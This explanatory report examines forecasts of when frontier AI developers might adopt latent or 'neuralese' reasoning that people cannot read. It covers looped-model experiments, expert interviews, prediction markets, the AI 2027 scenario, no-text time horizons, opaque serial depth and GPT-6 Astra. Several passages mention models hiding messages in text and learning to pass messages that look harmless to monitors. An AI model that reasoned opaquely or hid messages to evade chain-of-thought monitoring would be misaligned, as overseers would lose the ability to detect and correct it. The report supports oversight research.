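1. Run the whole text through the model in parallel, as usual.
2. Shift every final vector one position to the right and combine it with the token there.
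3. Run the whole text through again, still in parallel.

Training used one pass for 75% of the batches, two for 22% and three for 3%. The average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 passes, so training took about 28% more computation. This is a modest increase, since getting the same results otherwise takes about 50% more text. It is unknown whether the method still works in a model a hundred times larger.

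Instability is a related problem. When a model repeatedly applies the same operation to its own output, small errors can grow or all the differences can fade away. Two of Geiping's training runs failed before the third succeeded. In the first, the model ended up with the same vector for every token. In the second, it learned to ignore the output of the previous repeat, so 32 repeats were no better than one. The team fixed this by changing how the layers rescale their numbers and by making training updates much smaller. Wang and colleagues kept their model stable for as many as 1,000 feedback passes by using three passes in 3% of training batches. Without those batches, it broke down when it ran for longer than it had in training. They say they do not know exactly why three passes are enough, so a larger model could bring new failures.

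Latency, the time a user waits, is a drawback mainly for long loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every additional loop lengthens the wait for each token and usually takes more memory. According to Raschka, the Nanbeige team tried sharing one set of stored numbers between both repeats, which halved the memory but made the model worse. Matching the total computation does not remove the delay, because *SMELT*'s looped model still runs 18 layers in sequence, while the ordinary one runs 12. Time also limits training. Developers rarely let a run last longer than six months, so if each batch takes longer, the model trains on fewer batches.

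A company with a fixed budget also has to choose between more computation per token and more tokens. Astral Codex Ten uses this to explain why a developer might have a model loop a few times but not a thousand. The trade-off hardly affects methods that feed vectors back alongside the text, because the model has already computed those vectors. Wang's method adds less than 1% to the computation per token, and that of Xiong and colleagues adds about 1.1%. Latency therefore gives developers good reason to keep loops short, but little reason to keep reasoning in the text.

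The last two arguments are that readable reasoning has commercial value and safety value. Developers use it to find out why a model failed and to detect misuse, and customers use it to improve their prompts. It also makes possible the safety monitoring that Korbak and colleagues describe. Arike replies that companies are unlikely to give up a large capability advantage for long to keep these benefits. The weight these arguments deserve therefore depends on the size of the advantage, which so far is moderate. If results from small models carry over to large ones, a company that declined to use feedback could make up the difference by training on about 50% more text. Looping preserves the benefits of readable reasoning as long as the loops are short and the model still needs its chain of thought.

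There is some evidence from 2026 that companies do care. OpenAI's Pachocki, quoted by Raschka, called strengthening the monitoring of written reasoning a core goal of the company's research, although a stated goal is weaker evidence than a decision to forgo a better model. Pachocki also called this monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. If written reasoning becomes less informative anyway, developers will have less reason to protect it when a faster or more capable alternative comes along.

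## How do experts and prediction markets estimate when adoption will come?

The experiments with small models don't show when, or whether, a frontier developer will find deep hidden reasoning worth its drawbacks. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, estimates of the date or probability relied heavily on human judgement. Forecasters interviewed experts, drew up tables of percentages, opened prediction markets, wrote a scenario that gave a month for each event, and weighed the arguments themselves. Several of the resulting forecasts gave even odds of adoption by some point in 2027. They agree less than they seem to, because "adoption" could mean anything from running a few layers twice to giving up readable text altogether.

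### Interviews and a fixed scale

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) identified more than twenty ways in which people could lose the ability to audit AI systems, monitor them or investigate incidents. They drew on a literature review, their own analysis and interviews with 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-profits and universities.

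Taylor explains the ratings in an online summary. Each problem's severity, rated from low to extremely high, is how badly it would undermine a channel of oversight. Its likelihood is the chance that it reaches that severity before AI research becomes fully automated. The team rated likelihood with the PHIA yardstick, a UK government scale that assigns probability ranges to words, such as 55–75% for "likely".

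Fixed probability ranges for words like "likely" prevent a common misunderstanding, since one reader may otherwise take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. But they also hide differences between forecasters. Forecasters at 55% and 75% would both write "likely", even though the first thinks the event is barely more probable than not and the second thinks it is three times as probable as not.

A rating of this kind depends on both the probability of adoption and how much the adopted form damages monitoring. Suppose an analyst sees an 80% chance that leading developers adopt some form of latent reasoning in time, and a 50% chance that, if they do, the form they choose severely damages monitoring. The chance of severe damage is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, which is too low for "likely". The gap between the two probabilities could easily be this large, because some forms of latent reasoning, such as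 running a few layers twice, do little damage.

The deadline is also an event, the full automation of AI research, rather than a fixed date, so two people who give the same rating may expect very different things over the next twelve months. If full automation is one year away, a rating of 65%, the middle of the range, requires a 65% chance that the problem arrives within that year. If automation is eight years away, a steady chance of about 12% a year is enough.

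The authors made the ratings themselves after consulting 25 experts, so the ratings are not the experts' own opinion. Taylor adds that the experts do not necessarily endorse the recommendations. Interviews have an advantage over the other methods because staff at frontier developers may know about designs that outsiders have not seen. But they may not be free to discuss those designs, and some interviewees preferred not to be named.

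UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a blog post about the report, lists "whether latent reasoning architectures will take over" among the experts' open disputes. The post describes these architectures as designs that let a model reason entirely inside its internal state. A looped model that still writes out most of its reasoning does not fit that description, so two experts could both expect looped models to spread and still disagree about whether latent reasoning will take over. They could also disagree about how many developers would have to switch for that to count as a takeover.

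The report concludes much more firmly that current oversight is likely to get worse unless someone intervenes. That does not imply a high probability for latent reasoning. If twenty separate problems each had a 10% chance of occurring, and none affected the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real problems do affect each other, so the true figure would differ, but the example shows how someone can be confident that at least one problem will occur while doubting that any particular one will. UK AISI treats models' ability to recognise tests as a pressure that is already visible, and hidden reasoning as one that would severely weaken monitoring if it emerged.

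### Tables of ranges

The Longterm Wiki estimates how likely different designs are to dominate when AI becomes transformative. It gives agents built from models and surrounding code a 25–40% chance, and gives other designs ranges such as 5–15%.

If the designs on such a list exclude one another and cover every possibility, their probabilities must add up to 100%. Ranges can do this only if the low ends add up to no more than 100% and the high ends to no less. For example, a list might give one design 25–40% and several others 5–15% each. With three others, the high ends add up to 40 + 3 × 15 = 85%, so the list must be missing something. With sixteen, the low ends add up to 25 + 16 × 5 = 105%, so at least one range is too high. This is a weak test, because any number of others from four to fifteen passes, and passing does not show that the probabilities are right.

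The ranges also limit each other, because the probabilities must add up to 100% and the tops of the ranges add up to 160%. If the first design has a 40% chance, the other eight share the remaining 60%, an average of 7.5% each, so most of them must be in the lower half of their ranges.

Adding up the probabilities of different designs makes no sense if the designs overlap. An agent built from a model and code still contains a model, which might be a mixture-of-experts transformer with looped layers. All three descriptions could apply to the dominant system at once, so their probabilities could total far more than 100% without any error. To check a table, a forecaster has to separate the entries about the code around a model from those about its layers, and add up each group on its own.

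Ranges like these are best read as illustrations of how a writer ranks the options, for example that agents seem more likely to dominate than a design given 5–15%. They are hard to use as forecasts because "dominant" has no agreed measure and anyone placing a bet would need a single probability. A range for one probability is also ambiguous, since it might cover several people's opinions or one person's doubts about their own estimate.

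### What the traders were betting on

Prediction markets do produce single numbers. Manifold is a website where people bet play money, called mana, on future events. A share in "yes" pays one mana if the event happens, so a price of 0.39 corresponds to a probability of 39%. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy shares, which pushes the price up. Prices tend to be accurate when many informed people trade, because traders can profit by correcting mistakes.

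In spring 2026, traders in Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* gave a 39% chance of this happening by the start of 2027, 57% by the start of 2028 and 65% by the start of 2029. To count, the best available model must produce an internal vector, or latent, and then "reuse those same weights to process that latent at least once" before it writes any text. A mixture of latent and written reasoning also counts. The market's creator decides which model is best, mainly from reasoning tests, and does not trade in the market.

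The market's description quotes the Coconut paper at length, so a trader might have thought the question was about a latent chain of thought. Then a user asked about recurrence blocks and linked to the Huginn paper. The creator replied that they had taken a quick glance at it and that such a model would probably count. From November 2025, the market's page listed this as a rule, so a model that runs some of its layers twice qualifies. The rule became more important after reports that Astra loops. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) states that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed those reports.

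These prices estimate the chance that a qualifying model will take the lead at least once by each date. Once one does, every later date resolves to "yes", even if a conventional model regains the lead two weeks later.

The prices also imply a probability for each period: 39% before 2027, 18% (57 − 39) in 2027, 8% in 2028, and 35% later or never. If adoption had not happened by the start of 2027, the chance of it happening that year would be 18 out of the remaining 61, or about 30%. For 2028, the same calculation gives 8 out of 43, or about 19%. This rate may fall because each year without adoption is evidence that the method does not work well enough. It may also fall because traders priced each date separately, without working out what the prices implied together.

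Other markets cover neuralese, a term for latent reasoning in long chains of recurrence that people cannot read. Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* uses the term more loosely. It resolves YES if, by the end of 2030, "humans are unable to follow the thinking process" of a state-of-the-art model with millions of users. The creator would probably count a chain of thought that starts as English and becomes unintelligible with further training, and one that mixes text with images and video, but agreed with a user that the boundary is fuzzy. Traders put the probability at 86% in November 2025 and 70% in February 2026.

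Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* has a much more precise definition. It belongs to a research paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The architecture must let internal numbers pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without turning into tokens or another discrete form. A model that always runs its layers exactly twice would presumably not qualify, while Huginn, which lets users choose the number of repeats, would qualify if it were good enough. Any of the three to five best models can count, including one that a company uses only internally, as long as it is used for real work. In December 2025, traders put the probability at 38% by the start of 2027, 54% by 2028, 66% by 2029 and 87% by 2030.

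Roger's Manifold question, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, is tied to a milestone rather than a calendar date. The milestone is the first publicly announced AI that lets labs make as much progress in AI capabilities in 10 days as they would in 300 days with human workers and the AI tools of 2020. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, Roger explains that this moment matters because plans to monitor an AI's thoughts are much more likely to succeed if it thinks in text, and because some research on today's models will be less useful if the first systems that really matter work differently.

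A "yes" in this market requires at least a million operations per answer and no unreadable "path of more than 100k serial operations". The price was 56% in May 2025 and 47% in December. The remaining 53% in December covers more than hidden reasoning, because an AI that reasons in plain text but needs only half a million operations per answer would also resolve the market to "no". The price also depends on when traders expect transformative AI. If two traders both expect hidden reasoning to arrive in 2030, the one who expects transformative AI in 2028 should bet "yes" and the one who expects it in 2035 should bet "no".

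The table applies these rules to four designs that a leading model might have, assuming it gives long answers. The creators have not ruled on every case, so some entries are interpretations.

| Design | Latent-space market | Neuralese by end of 2030 | At least one model uses neuralese | Roger's market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs some layers twice, writes a clear chain of thought | Counts | Probably does not count | Probably does not count | Still text |
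| Replaces its chain of thought with 1,000 latent vectors | Counts | Counts | Counts | Not text |
| Passes vectors along with each written token | Unclear | Depends on whether people can follow the text | Counts | Not text, if the chain is long enough |
| Ordinary transformer whose chain of thought turns into gibberish | Does not count | Counts | Does not count | Not text |

Only the latent chain of thought has the same effect in all four markets. The mildest change, running layers twice, clearly counts in just one. Gibberish from an ordinary transformer counts as neuralese in the market on 2030 and as a failure to use text in Roger's market, even though the architecture is unchanged. A forecaster interested in architecture should therefore give the 86% and 70% figures less weight than their precise deadline might suggest.

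### When a few people set the price

The Manifold prices came from very few traders. The latent-space market had 16, the neuralese market for 2030 grew from 20 to 22, and Roger's grew from 9 to 10.

Two related markets show what can go wrong. On 30 October 2025, Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* had one trader. A day later, the market on whether at least one such model would use it had three, according to Manifold. The definitions are the same, so "all" can never be more probable than "at least one". On four of the nine dates, it was:

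| By | At least one model | All models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 28% | 34% |
| 1 July 2027 | 46% | 50% |
| 1 January 2028 | 52% | 59% |
| 1 July 2028 | 54% | 66% |

A trader could have made a guaranteed profit from this. For July 2028, a "yes" share on at least one leading model using neuralese cost 0.54, and a "no" share on all of them using it cost 0.34, for a total of 0.88. The first share would pay 1 if every leading model used neuralese by then, the second would pay 1 if none did, and both would pay if only some did. The trader would therefore gain at least 0.12 per pair, although buying many shares would move the prices and shrink the gain. Traders in a busy market would have closed the gap quickly, but here the reward was play money that might not arrive for almost three years, so they had little reason to act.

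Even where prices are consistent, a single small bet can move them. Between May and December 2025, total trading in Roger's market rose from 183 to 208 mana while the price fell from 56% to 47%. New users start with 1,000 mana, so any one of them could have caused the drop with a small part of their opening balance. The drop is therefore not good evidence of a general loss of confidence in readable AI.

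An unchanged price can also mislead. The latent-space market had the same three prices in April 2026 as Manifold shows for March. Total trading had risen only from about 3,500 to 3,600 mana, and the number of traders had not changed. People had hardly reconsidered the question in April, so the April prices add almost nothing to the March ones.

Prices in small markets deserve less trust than prices in markets with thousands of traders and real money. Still, a few well-informed traders can beat a large crowd, and the public rules of small markets are a clear strength.

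Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids part of the problem. Its users submit probabilities and the site combines them, so no one gains influence by betting more. By August 2025, 13 people had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025). Their median was 19 June 2027, but the middle half of their forecast spanned about two years. They put a 25% chance on a release before 18 September 2026 and a 25% chance on one after 11 September 2028, including about 10% after the start of 2030.

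By November 2025, according to Metaculus, the number of forecasters had grown to 49 and the forecast date had moved to 1 December 2027, more than five months later than it had been three months before. Some forecasters may have changed their minds, but at least 36 were new, almost three times as many as in the original group, so the date could have moved even if nobody did. Telling the difference would require comparing the same people's forecasts at both times.

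### A month in a scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and exceed human abilities. In March 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain gives its AI neuralese recurrence and memory. The AI no longer has to pass its thoughts on as text, which makes them much harder for people to read.

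Writing a scenario forces the writers to check whether its parts fit together. If an AI automates research in a given month, it must have had enough chips, money and training in the months before. A table of separate probabilities cannot show such dependencies. The drawback is that a scenario gives each event a single date, such as "March 2027", without a range or probability, even when the writers consider many dates plausible.

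The writers expressed doubt about this part of the story. In a passage quoted in the post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, they suggest that companies might instead train their models' English reasoning to look nice, and that the models might learn to communicate in messages that seem harmless to monitors. The plot would then work much as before, without any new architecture. They also allow that the first AIs to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English. That would make misaligned behaviour far easier to notice, and the writers say the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

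The Metaculus forecast from August 2025 gives a rough idea of how bold the scenario's date was. The end of March 2027 falls between the forecast's first quartile and its median. If the probability rises evenly between those two points, forecasters gave about a 43% chance of a release by then. But they were forecasting a public release, whereas OpenBrain first uses neuralese internally. A company could therefore match the scenario's date and still release its model too late for the Metaculus question.

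### One person's judgement

Arike's forecast comes closest to a conclusion drawn from stated reasons. Arike set out the case on each side in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, then compared the result with two markets. Roger's market stood at 47% for text. A market from the AI researcher Leo Gao, on whether transformers would still be the best language models by 2026, stood at 91%. Arike was slightly more optimistic than both about sticking with transformers, but was not much closer to a confident opinion about whether neuralese would eventually win.

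Arike's forecast amounts to a little over 47% on Roger's question. It is less precise than the exact market price suggests, since "slightly" could mean 50% or 55%. Arike also started from a market with about ten traders, so the forecast shares some of that market's weaknesses.

Gao's question is a poor guide to hidden reasoning. Looped transformers and transformers that feed their vectors back in as input are still transformers, so every leading model could have switched to one of these designs without changing the answer. A non-transformer could also write out all its reasoning in clear text. The 91% mainly shows that people did not expect a completely new kind of model within a short time.

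Arike's method is useful because readers can see where they disagree with it. In the discussion under the post, Arike said the open question was whether and when neuralese would make models meaningfully more capable. Arike expected efficiency to decide the matter in the end, and thought one of the better reasons to doubt a switch was that readable reasoning helps researchers find a model's weaknesses and design training to fix them. Readers who know this reasoning can update the forecast when a new experiment appears. For example, the large gains from looping in mixture-of-experts models in 2026 should raise the estimate for looping but hardly change the estimate for replacing the chain of thought.

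The method is hard to check because no fixed rule turns its thirteen arguments into a percentage. Two people who accept all thirteen can reach different numbers by weighing them differently. A single large jump in capability could outweigh all seven of Arike's arguments against a transition, so having more arguments on one side does not make that side more likely.

### The estimates side by side

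The table gives the estimates in their original form. Dates in the last column refer to the start of the year unless otherwise stated.

| Source | Question | Date made | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | When does a leading company adopt neuralese? | April 2025 | March 2027 |
| Manifold, Roger's market | Will early transformative AI primarily use text? | May 2025 | 56% |
| Manifold, Roger's market | Same question | December 2025 | 47% |
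| Metaculus | When does the public first get a model with neuralese recurrence? | August 2025 | Median 19 June 2027 |
| Metaculus | Same question | November 2025 | 1 December 2027 |
| Manifold | Do all leading reasoning models use neuralese? | October 2025 | 34% by 2027, 59% by 2028, 66% by 2029, 83% by 2030 |
| Manifold | Does at least one leading reasoning model use neuralese? | December 2025 | 38% by 2027, 54% by 2028, 66% by 2029, 87% by 2030 |
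| Arike | Will early transformative AI primarily use text? | Late 2025 | Slightly above 47% |
| Manifold | Does a leading model think in a way people cannot follow? | November 2025 | 86% by the end of 2030 |
| Manifold | Same question | February 2026 | 70% by the end of 2030 |
| Manifold | Does the best model reason in latent space, loops included? | March and April 2026 | 39% by 2027, 57% by 2028, 65% by 2029 |
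| Taylor and colleagues | Will latent reasoning architectures take over? | May 2026 | Experts disagreed |
| Longterm Wiki | Will agents built from models and code dominate when AI becomes transformative? | Online in 2026 | 25–40% |

Three of the questions are about when a first model will appear, and their forecasts are close. The latent-space market put the probability of this happening by the start of 2027 at 39%, and the market on at least one model put it at 38%. The Metaculus forecast from August 2025 implies about 35% if the probability rises evenly between its quartiles. For the start of 2028, the two markets had 57% and 54%. The later Metaculus date of 1 December 2027 fits these numbers well if it is a median like the earlier one.

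Such close agreement is a little suspicious, because the two questions are not equally hard to satisfy. The latent-space market counts simple loops, which should raise its price. It also requires the single best model to use them, which should lower its price, while the other market counts any of the top three to five models, including unreleased ones. These differences may cancel out, or many traders may have felt that "neuralese" was about as likely as not by the end of 2027 and not studied the rules.

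The estimates are not independent either. The market on 2030 took its question from Scott Alexander's list of takeaways from *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, and the market's creator planned to defer to his interpretation. Metaculus opened its question two months after the scenario came out and used the scenario's term, "neuralese recurrence". Arike worked from Roger's price. If forecasters had read the same scenario and looked at each other's numbers, averaging all the estimates would count some opinions several times.

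For a forecast about readable reasoning, the most useful comparison is between questions with different thresholds. Traders gave a 57% chance that the best model would use any latent reasoning by the start of 2028. Someone who thinks a simple loop is the most likely way to get there should put the chance of a latent chain of thought by that date well below 57%. None of these markets provides that lower number, because none covers both changes under the same rules and deadline. A forecaster can estimate it by dividing up the 57%. If two-thirds of it came from models that only run some layers a few times, about 19% would be left for everything deeper. The two-thirds is a guess, but stating it at least shows which part of the estimate came from the market and which part the forecaster added.

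## How can an adoption date be extrapolated from measurements?

Forecasters can rely less on judgement if they extend the trend in something researchers have measured in many models. Two measurements relate to hidden reasoning. The no-text time horizon comes from test scores and shows how hard a question a model can answer without writing out its reasoning. Opaque serial depth depends only on the model's design. Projecting either one forward is simple arithmetic, but turning the result into an adoption date takes further assumptions about what developers will do.

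### Testing models that may not write

The main study of no-text horizons is *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026 that Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Think Fast* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026), on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The questions covered maths, coding, general knowledge, using software tools, and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. A model's 50% horizon is the time a person typically needs for a question that the model gets right half the time.

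Some benchmarks already had records of how long people took. For others, the team timed small groups of people, who could use a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. For the rest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times after seeing examples.

The team wrote prompts for each benchmark and restricted the answer format to keep the models from reasoning in text. One coding prompt also banned comments in the code and planning inside print statements, because a model could reason in either. The main trend uses only questions with short answers, which leave little room for written reasoning.

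The team then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. Suppose a model answers 80% of half-minute questions and 20% of 18-minute questions. On a logarithmic scale, 3 minutes is halfway between the two times, since it is six times half a minute and a sixth of 18 minutes. The curve therefore crosses 50% at 3 minutes, which is the model's horizon.

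Finally, the team plotted the horizons against the models' release dates and fitted an exponential trend. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times. Each time, they varied the human times and drew a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and runs, in which some appeared more than once and others not at all.

Ward and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. The trend held when they left out any single model, and doubling times for separate subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days. When they kept only the questions with measured human times, the central estimate changed little, to 349 days, but the interval widened to 166 to 1,883 days. So Claude's estimates of human times do not seem to have biased the result much, but without them the data would barely rule out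 very slow growth.

The estimate for any one model is much less certain than the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September 2026, reports a 95% interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes for GPT-5.5. At one doubling every 373 days, the time horizon would take more than six years to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. The interval is wide partly because models perform so unevenly across tasks. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 100% of the arithmetic questions but solved only 3% of the KenKen number-grid puzzles.

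The team also measured difficulty without relying on human times. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and counted the tokens in its shortest successful chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 can correctly answer questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens half the time. Across models, this token count doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days. The estimate looks more precise than the one based on human times, but its interval leaves out any uncertainty in the token counts.

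These results are a lower bound on hidden reasoning. Reasoning models may perform below their ability when they have to answer immediately, and a model could hide reasoning in text that looks innocent. However, some of the questions test recall, so part of the growth may come from models knowing more facts.

### Projecting the horizon

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, it follows the formula

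T = T₀ × 2^(days / doubling time)

where T₀ is the horizon at the start and T the horizon after the given number of days. The table starts from 3 minutes on 1 May 2026, just after the last model in the data, and uses the central doubling time and both ends of its interval.

| Doubling time | 1 January 2027 (245 days) | 1 January 2028 (610 days) | 1 January 2030 (1,341 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 days | 8.3 minutes | 38 minutes | 13 hours |
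| 373 days | 4.7 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 691 days | 3.8 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

The fast projection is about twice as long as the slow one after eight months, seven times as long by 2028, and 68 times as long by 2030. The ratio doubles about every 220 days because a small error in a growth rate compounds just as the growth does. A forecast for next year can therefore be useful even when the same data barely constrain the forecast for 2030.

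Ward and colleagues published lower central projections of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Theirs are lower because they extended the fitted line, which passes through roughly 2 minutes in spring 2026, below GPT-5.5. With 2 minutes as the starting point, the formula gives 6 and 24 minutes, close to their figures. A forecaster who starts from the latest model assumes that its lead over the trend will last, while one who starts from the line assumes that the lead was luck or a one-off.

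The starting point matters less than whether the trend continues. The interval of 167 to 691 days reflects variation among the benchmarks, questions and runs, but does not account for a new training method or architecture that changes the growth rate. Estimates of such rates can change quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (May 2026) lowered the estimated doubling time of a comparable trend from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. GPT-6 Astra may have broken the no-text trend. UK AISI measured its horizon at about 40 minutes, on maths alone, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

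The projections also extend beyond the range that the tests cover well. Very few of the short-answer questions take people longer than half an hour. A model with a 25-minute horizon would get nearly all the easier questions right, and there would be few harder ones for measuring where its success rate falls to 50%. The September follow-up ran into this problem and concluded that reliable measurements will need new, longer tasks.

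### Calculating opaque serial depth

Measuring opaque serial depth, the number of steps a model takes before it produces readable text, requires no test questions. Anyone who knows a model's design and how its developer plans to train it can calculate an upper limit on it.

Sheffield and colleagues count a point in the computation as readable only if it meets three conditions. The model must first have learned to produce human-style material there, such as text, code or images. It must be limited to the tokens it learned at that stage. And it must not have been trained to use those tokens as a code for another kind of data, such as its own internal numbers.

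The depth of Gemma 3 1B is at most 1,954 steps. The model represents each token with 1,152 numbers, and adding them up in pairs takes 11 rounds. Each slot of the imagined circuit holds two of these numbers, which saves a round, so the sum takes 10 steps. Each layer does several such sums in a row. In 22 of the 26 layers, the attention block covers 512 tokens and takes 45 steps, and the MLP block takes 28, for a total of 73. In the other four layers, attention covers all 32,768 tokens, which adds 6 steps to each. Choosing the output token takes another 32 steps, so the total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

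Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose rules give higher numbers, wrote a program that does such calculations in seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those they calculated by hand, because it misses some shortcuts. They used it to compare a mixture-of-experts model, which had a depth of 4,096, with Gemma 3 12B, a dense model of similar active size, which had a depth of 11,268. They ran the mixture-of-experts model on much shorter texts, but by their formula the extra length adds only 128 steps to Gemma's depth, so it explains little of the gap. A more likely reason is that experts sit side by side, so a developer can reach a given size with fewer layers.

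The two teams also worked out how depth changes in a range of existing and proposed designs:

| Change to an ordinary transformer | Effect on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Mamba layers, or the linear attention in Kimi K3 | Moderate rise |
| Recurrent layers that must handle tokens one after another | Adds steps for every token of text |
| Loops whose repeats share one store of numbers for earlier text | Grows in proportion to the number of tokens |
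| Reasoning in newly invented tokens with no human meaning | Multiplies by the number of such tokens |
| Diffusion that passes only ordinary tokens between steps | Hardly any change |
| Updating the model's own weights while it answers | Adds to the depth with every update |

Some of these entries rest on judgement. DiffusionGemma's 28.6-fold depth, for instance, assumes that its intermediate steps are unreadable and that it runs all 48 of them. In practice it usually stops after 12 to 16, which makes it about a third as deep. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* makes a case for calling the steps readable, based partly on an experiment that cut the numbers passed between steps down to the eight most probable tokens at each position. The model's test scores did not fall.

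The measure can also count steps that could not contain any reasoning. DeepSeek V4-Pro rescales small groups of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers, and each rescaling takes 100 steps, for 12,200 in all. The procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and uses nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition. The resulting error is small compared with the changes they worry about most, since a latent chain of thought with 1,000 steps would multiply the depth by 1,000.

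Without such changes, depth grows slowly. Among open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If developers divide extra compute evenly between larger models and more training data, active parameters rise with the square root of compute, and depth rises with the eighth root of compute. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so depth should grow by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years.

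The no-text horizon has almost doubled every year. This rate is not strictly comparable with the growth in steps, because the horizon is measured in human minutes on mostly closed models, and the steps are counted in open ones. Still, the difference suggests that models have become better at using their steps, rather than gaining many more. A longer horizon is therefore weak evidence of a new architecture. For example, a model can learn to do in one pass what it used to write out over several, which raises its horizon without changing its depth.

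### From a projection to an adoption date

To get a date from the horizon trend, a forecaster has to choose a level at which adoption becomes likely. If that level is 60 minutes, the horizon has to grow twentyfold from 3 minutes, which takes log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 doublings. That gives September 2030 at the central rate, with April 2028 and July 2034 at the two ends of the interval. If the level is 15 minutes, the central date is two years earlier, in September 2028. No experiment has shown that either level, or any other, would lead a developer to change its architecture, so the dates depend as much on this assumption as on the data.

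Better no-text ability could make a switch either less or more attractive. If a design moves 80% of a model's written reasoning into its internal numbers, it saves 8,000 tokens on a task that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning today. But if ordinary models get so good at answering at once that the task takes only 2,000 tokens, the same design saves just 1,600, and a developer has less reason to accept its drawbacks. On the other hand, a model that does more useful work in each pass might gain more from every extra hidden pass, which would make hidden reasoning more valuable.

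Past growth does not show which effect is larger. Ward and colleagues compare their trend with an earlier one for software tasks, where models could write out their reasoning and the horizon doubled every 182 days. The two horizons grew at similar rates until GPT-4, but most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. Developers have evidently made large gains without giving up text, which weakens any claim that they will soon have to. But they also put far more work into written reasoning, so the comparison does not show what the same effort would have achieved with hidden reasoning.

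Extrapolating a trend can also fail to predict the switch because the switch breaks the trend. If a developer runs a model's whole stack of layers twice, depth doubles in a single release, which would otherwise take more than three years. The no-text horizon may jump at the same time. Both measurements would then show the change only after the developer had made it, so they are better for detecting adoption than for predicting it. Depth is the more direct measurement, if the company publishes it.

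Developers also weigh factors that neither curve includes. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, "all else equal", until other methods give similar insight. All else will seldom be equal, since a company would consider an opaque design only if it expected better or cheaper results. At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki went further, saying the company would stop scaling if its ability to monitor alignment fell "beyond a certain level", according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*. To use that statement in a forecast, a forecaster would need to know what the level is.

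Commercial pressure, by contrast, encourages adoption. *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* (Olson, September 2026) argues that hidden reasoning offers a competitive advantage and that better models bring in the revenue OpenAI needs before a stock market listing. It also notes reports that OpenAI limited Astra's use of recurrent depth so that its researchers could still monitor the chain of thought. If those reports are right, the extent of OpenAI's adoption depended on policy as well as technical feasibility, so two companies with identical test results could adopt the same design years apart.

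AI companies have some of the missing information. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks developers to publish how they trade performance against monitorability, and the rough share of research computing power and number of researchers they devote to opaque designs. It also asks for externally verified reports on the depth of unreleased models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier. These disclosures could reveal a switch to an opaque design well before a product launch.

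The proposal also suggests comparing the gain in no-text ability with the gain in overall ability. Suppose each point that past models gained on an overall index came with half a point on a no-text index. A new design that adds four points overall should then add about two on the no-text index. If it adds six there instead, it has probably made hidden reasoning in particular easier, and a forecaster should take that more seriously than a rise in the no-text score alone. The comparison can't show whether the company will use the design, and a large increase in the staff and computing power behind it would be a better sign.

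## What did GPT-6 Astra show about the earlier forecasts?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was the first frontier model credibly reported to use looping, so forecasters could compare their questions with a real case. If the reports are right, Astra probably meets the loosest definition of latent reasoning but falls far short of the strictest. It is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much of the difference is due to the architecture.

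### From a leak to an official statement

At the start of September, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing a person familiar with the model's development. The article said the technique made Astra better but can also leave less of a model's thinking visible. It said people at OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took the technique much further, though the reduced visibility was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself.

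About four hours later, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He wanted to stop other developers from giving up readable reasoning in the mistaken belief that OpenAI had already done so.

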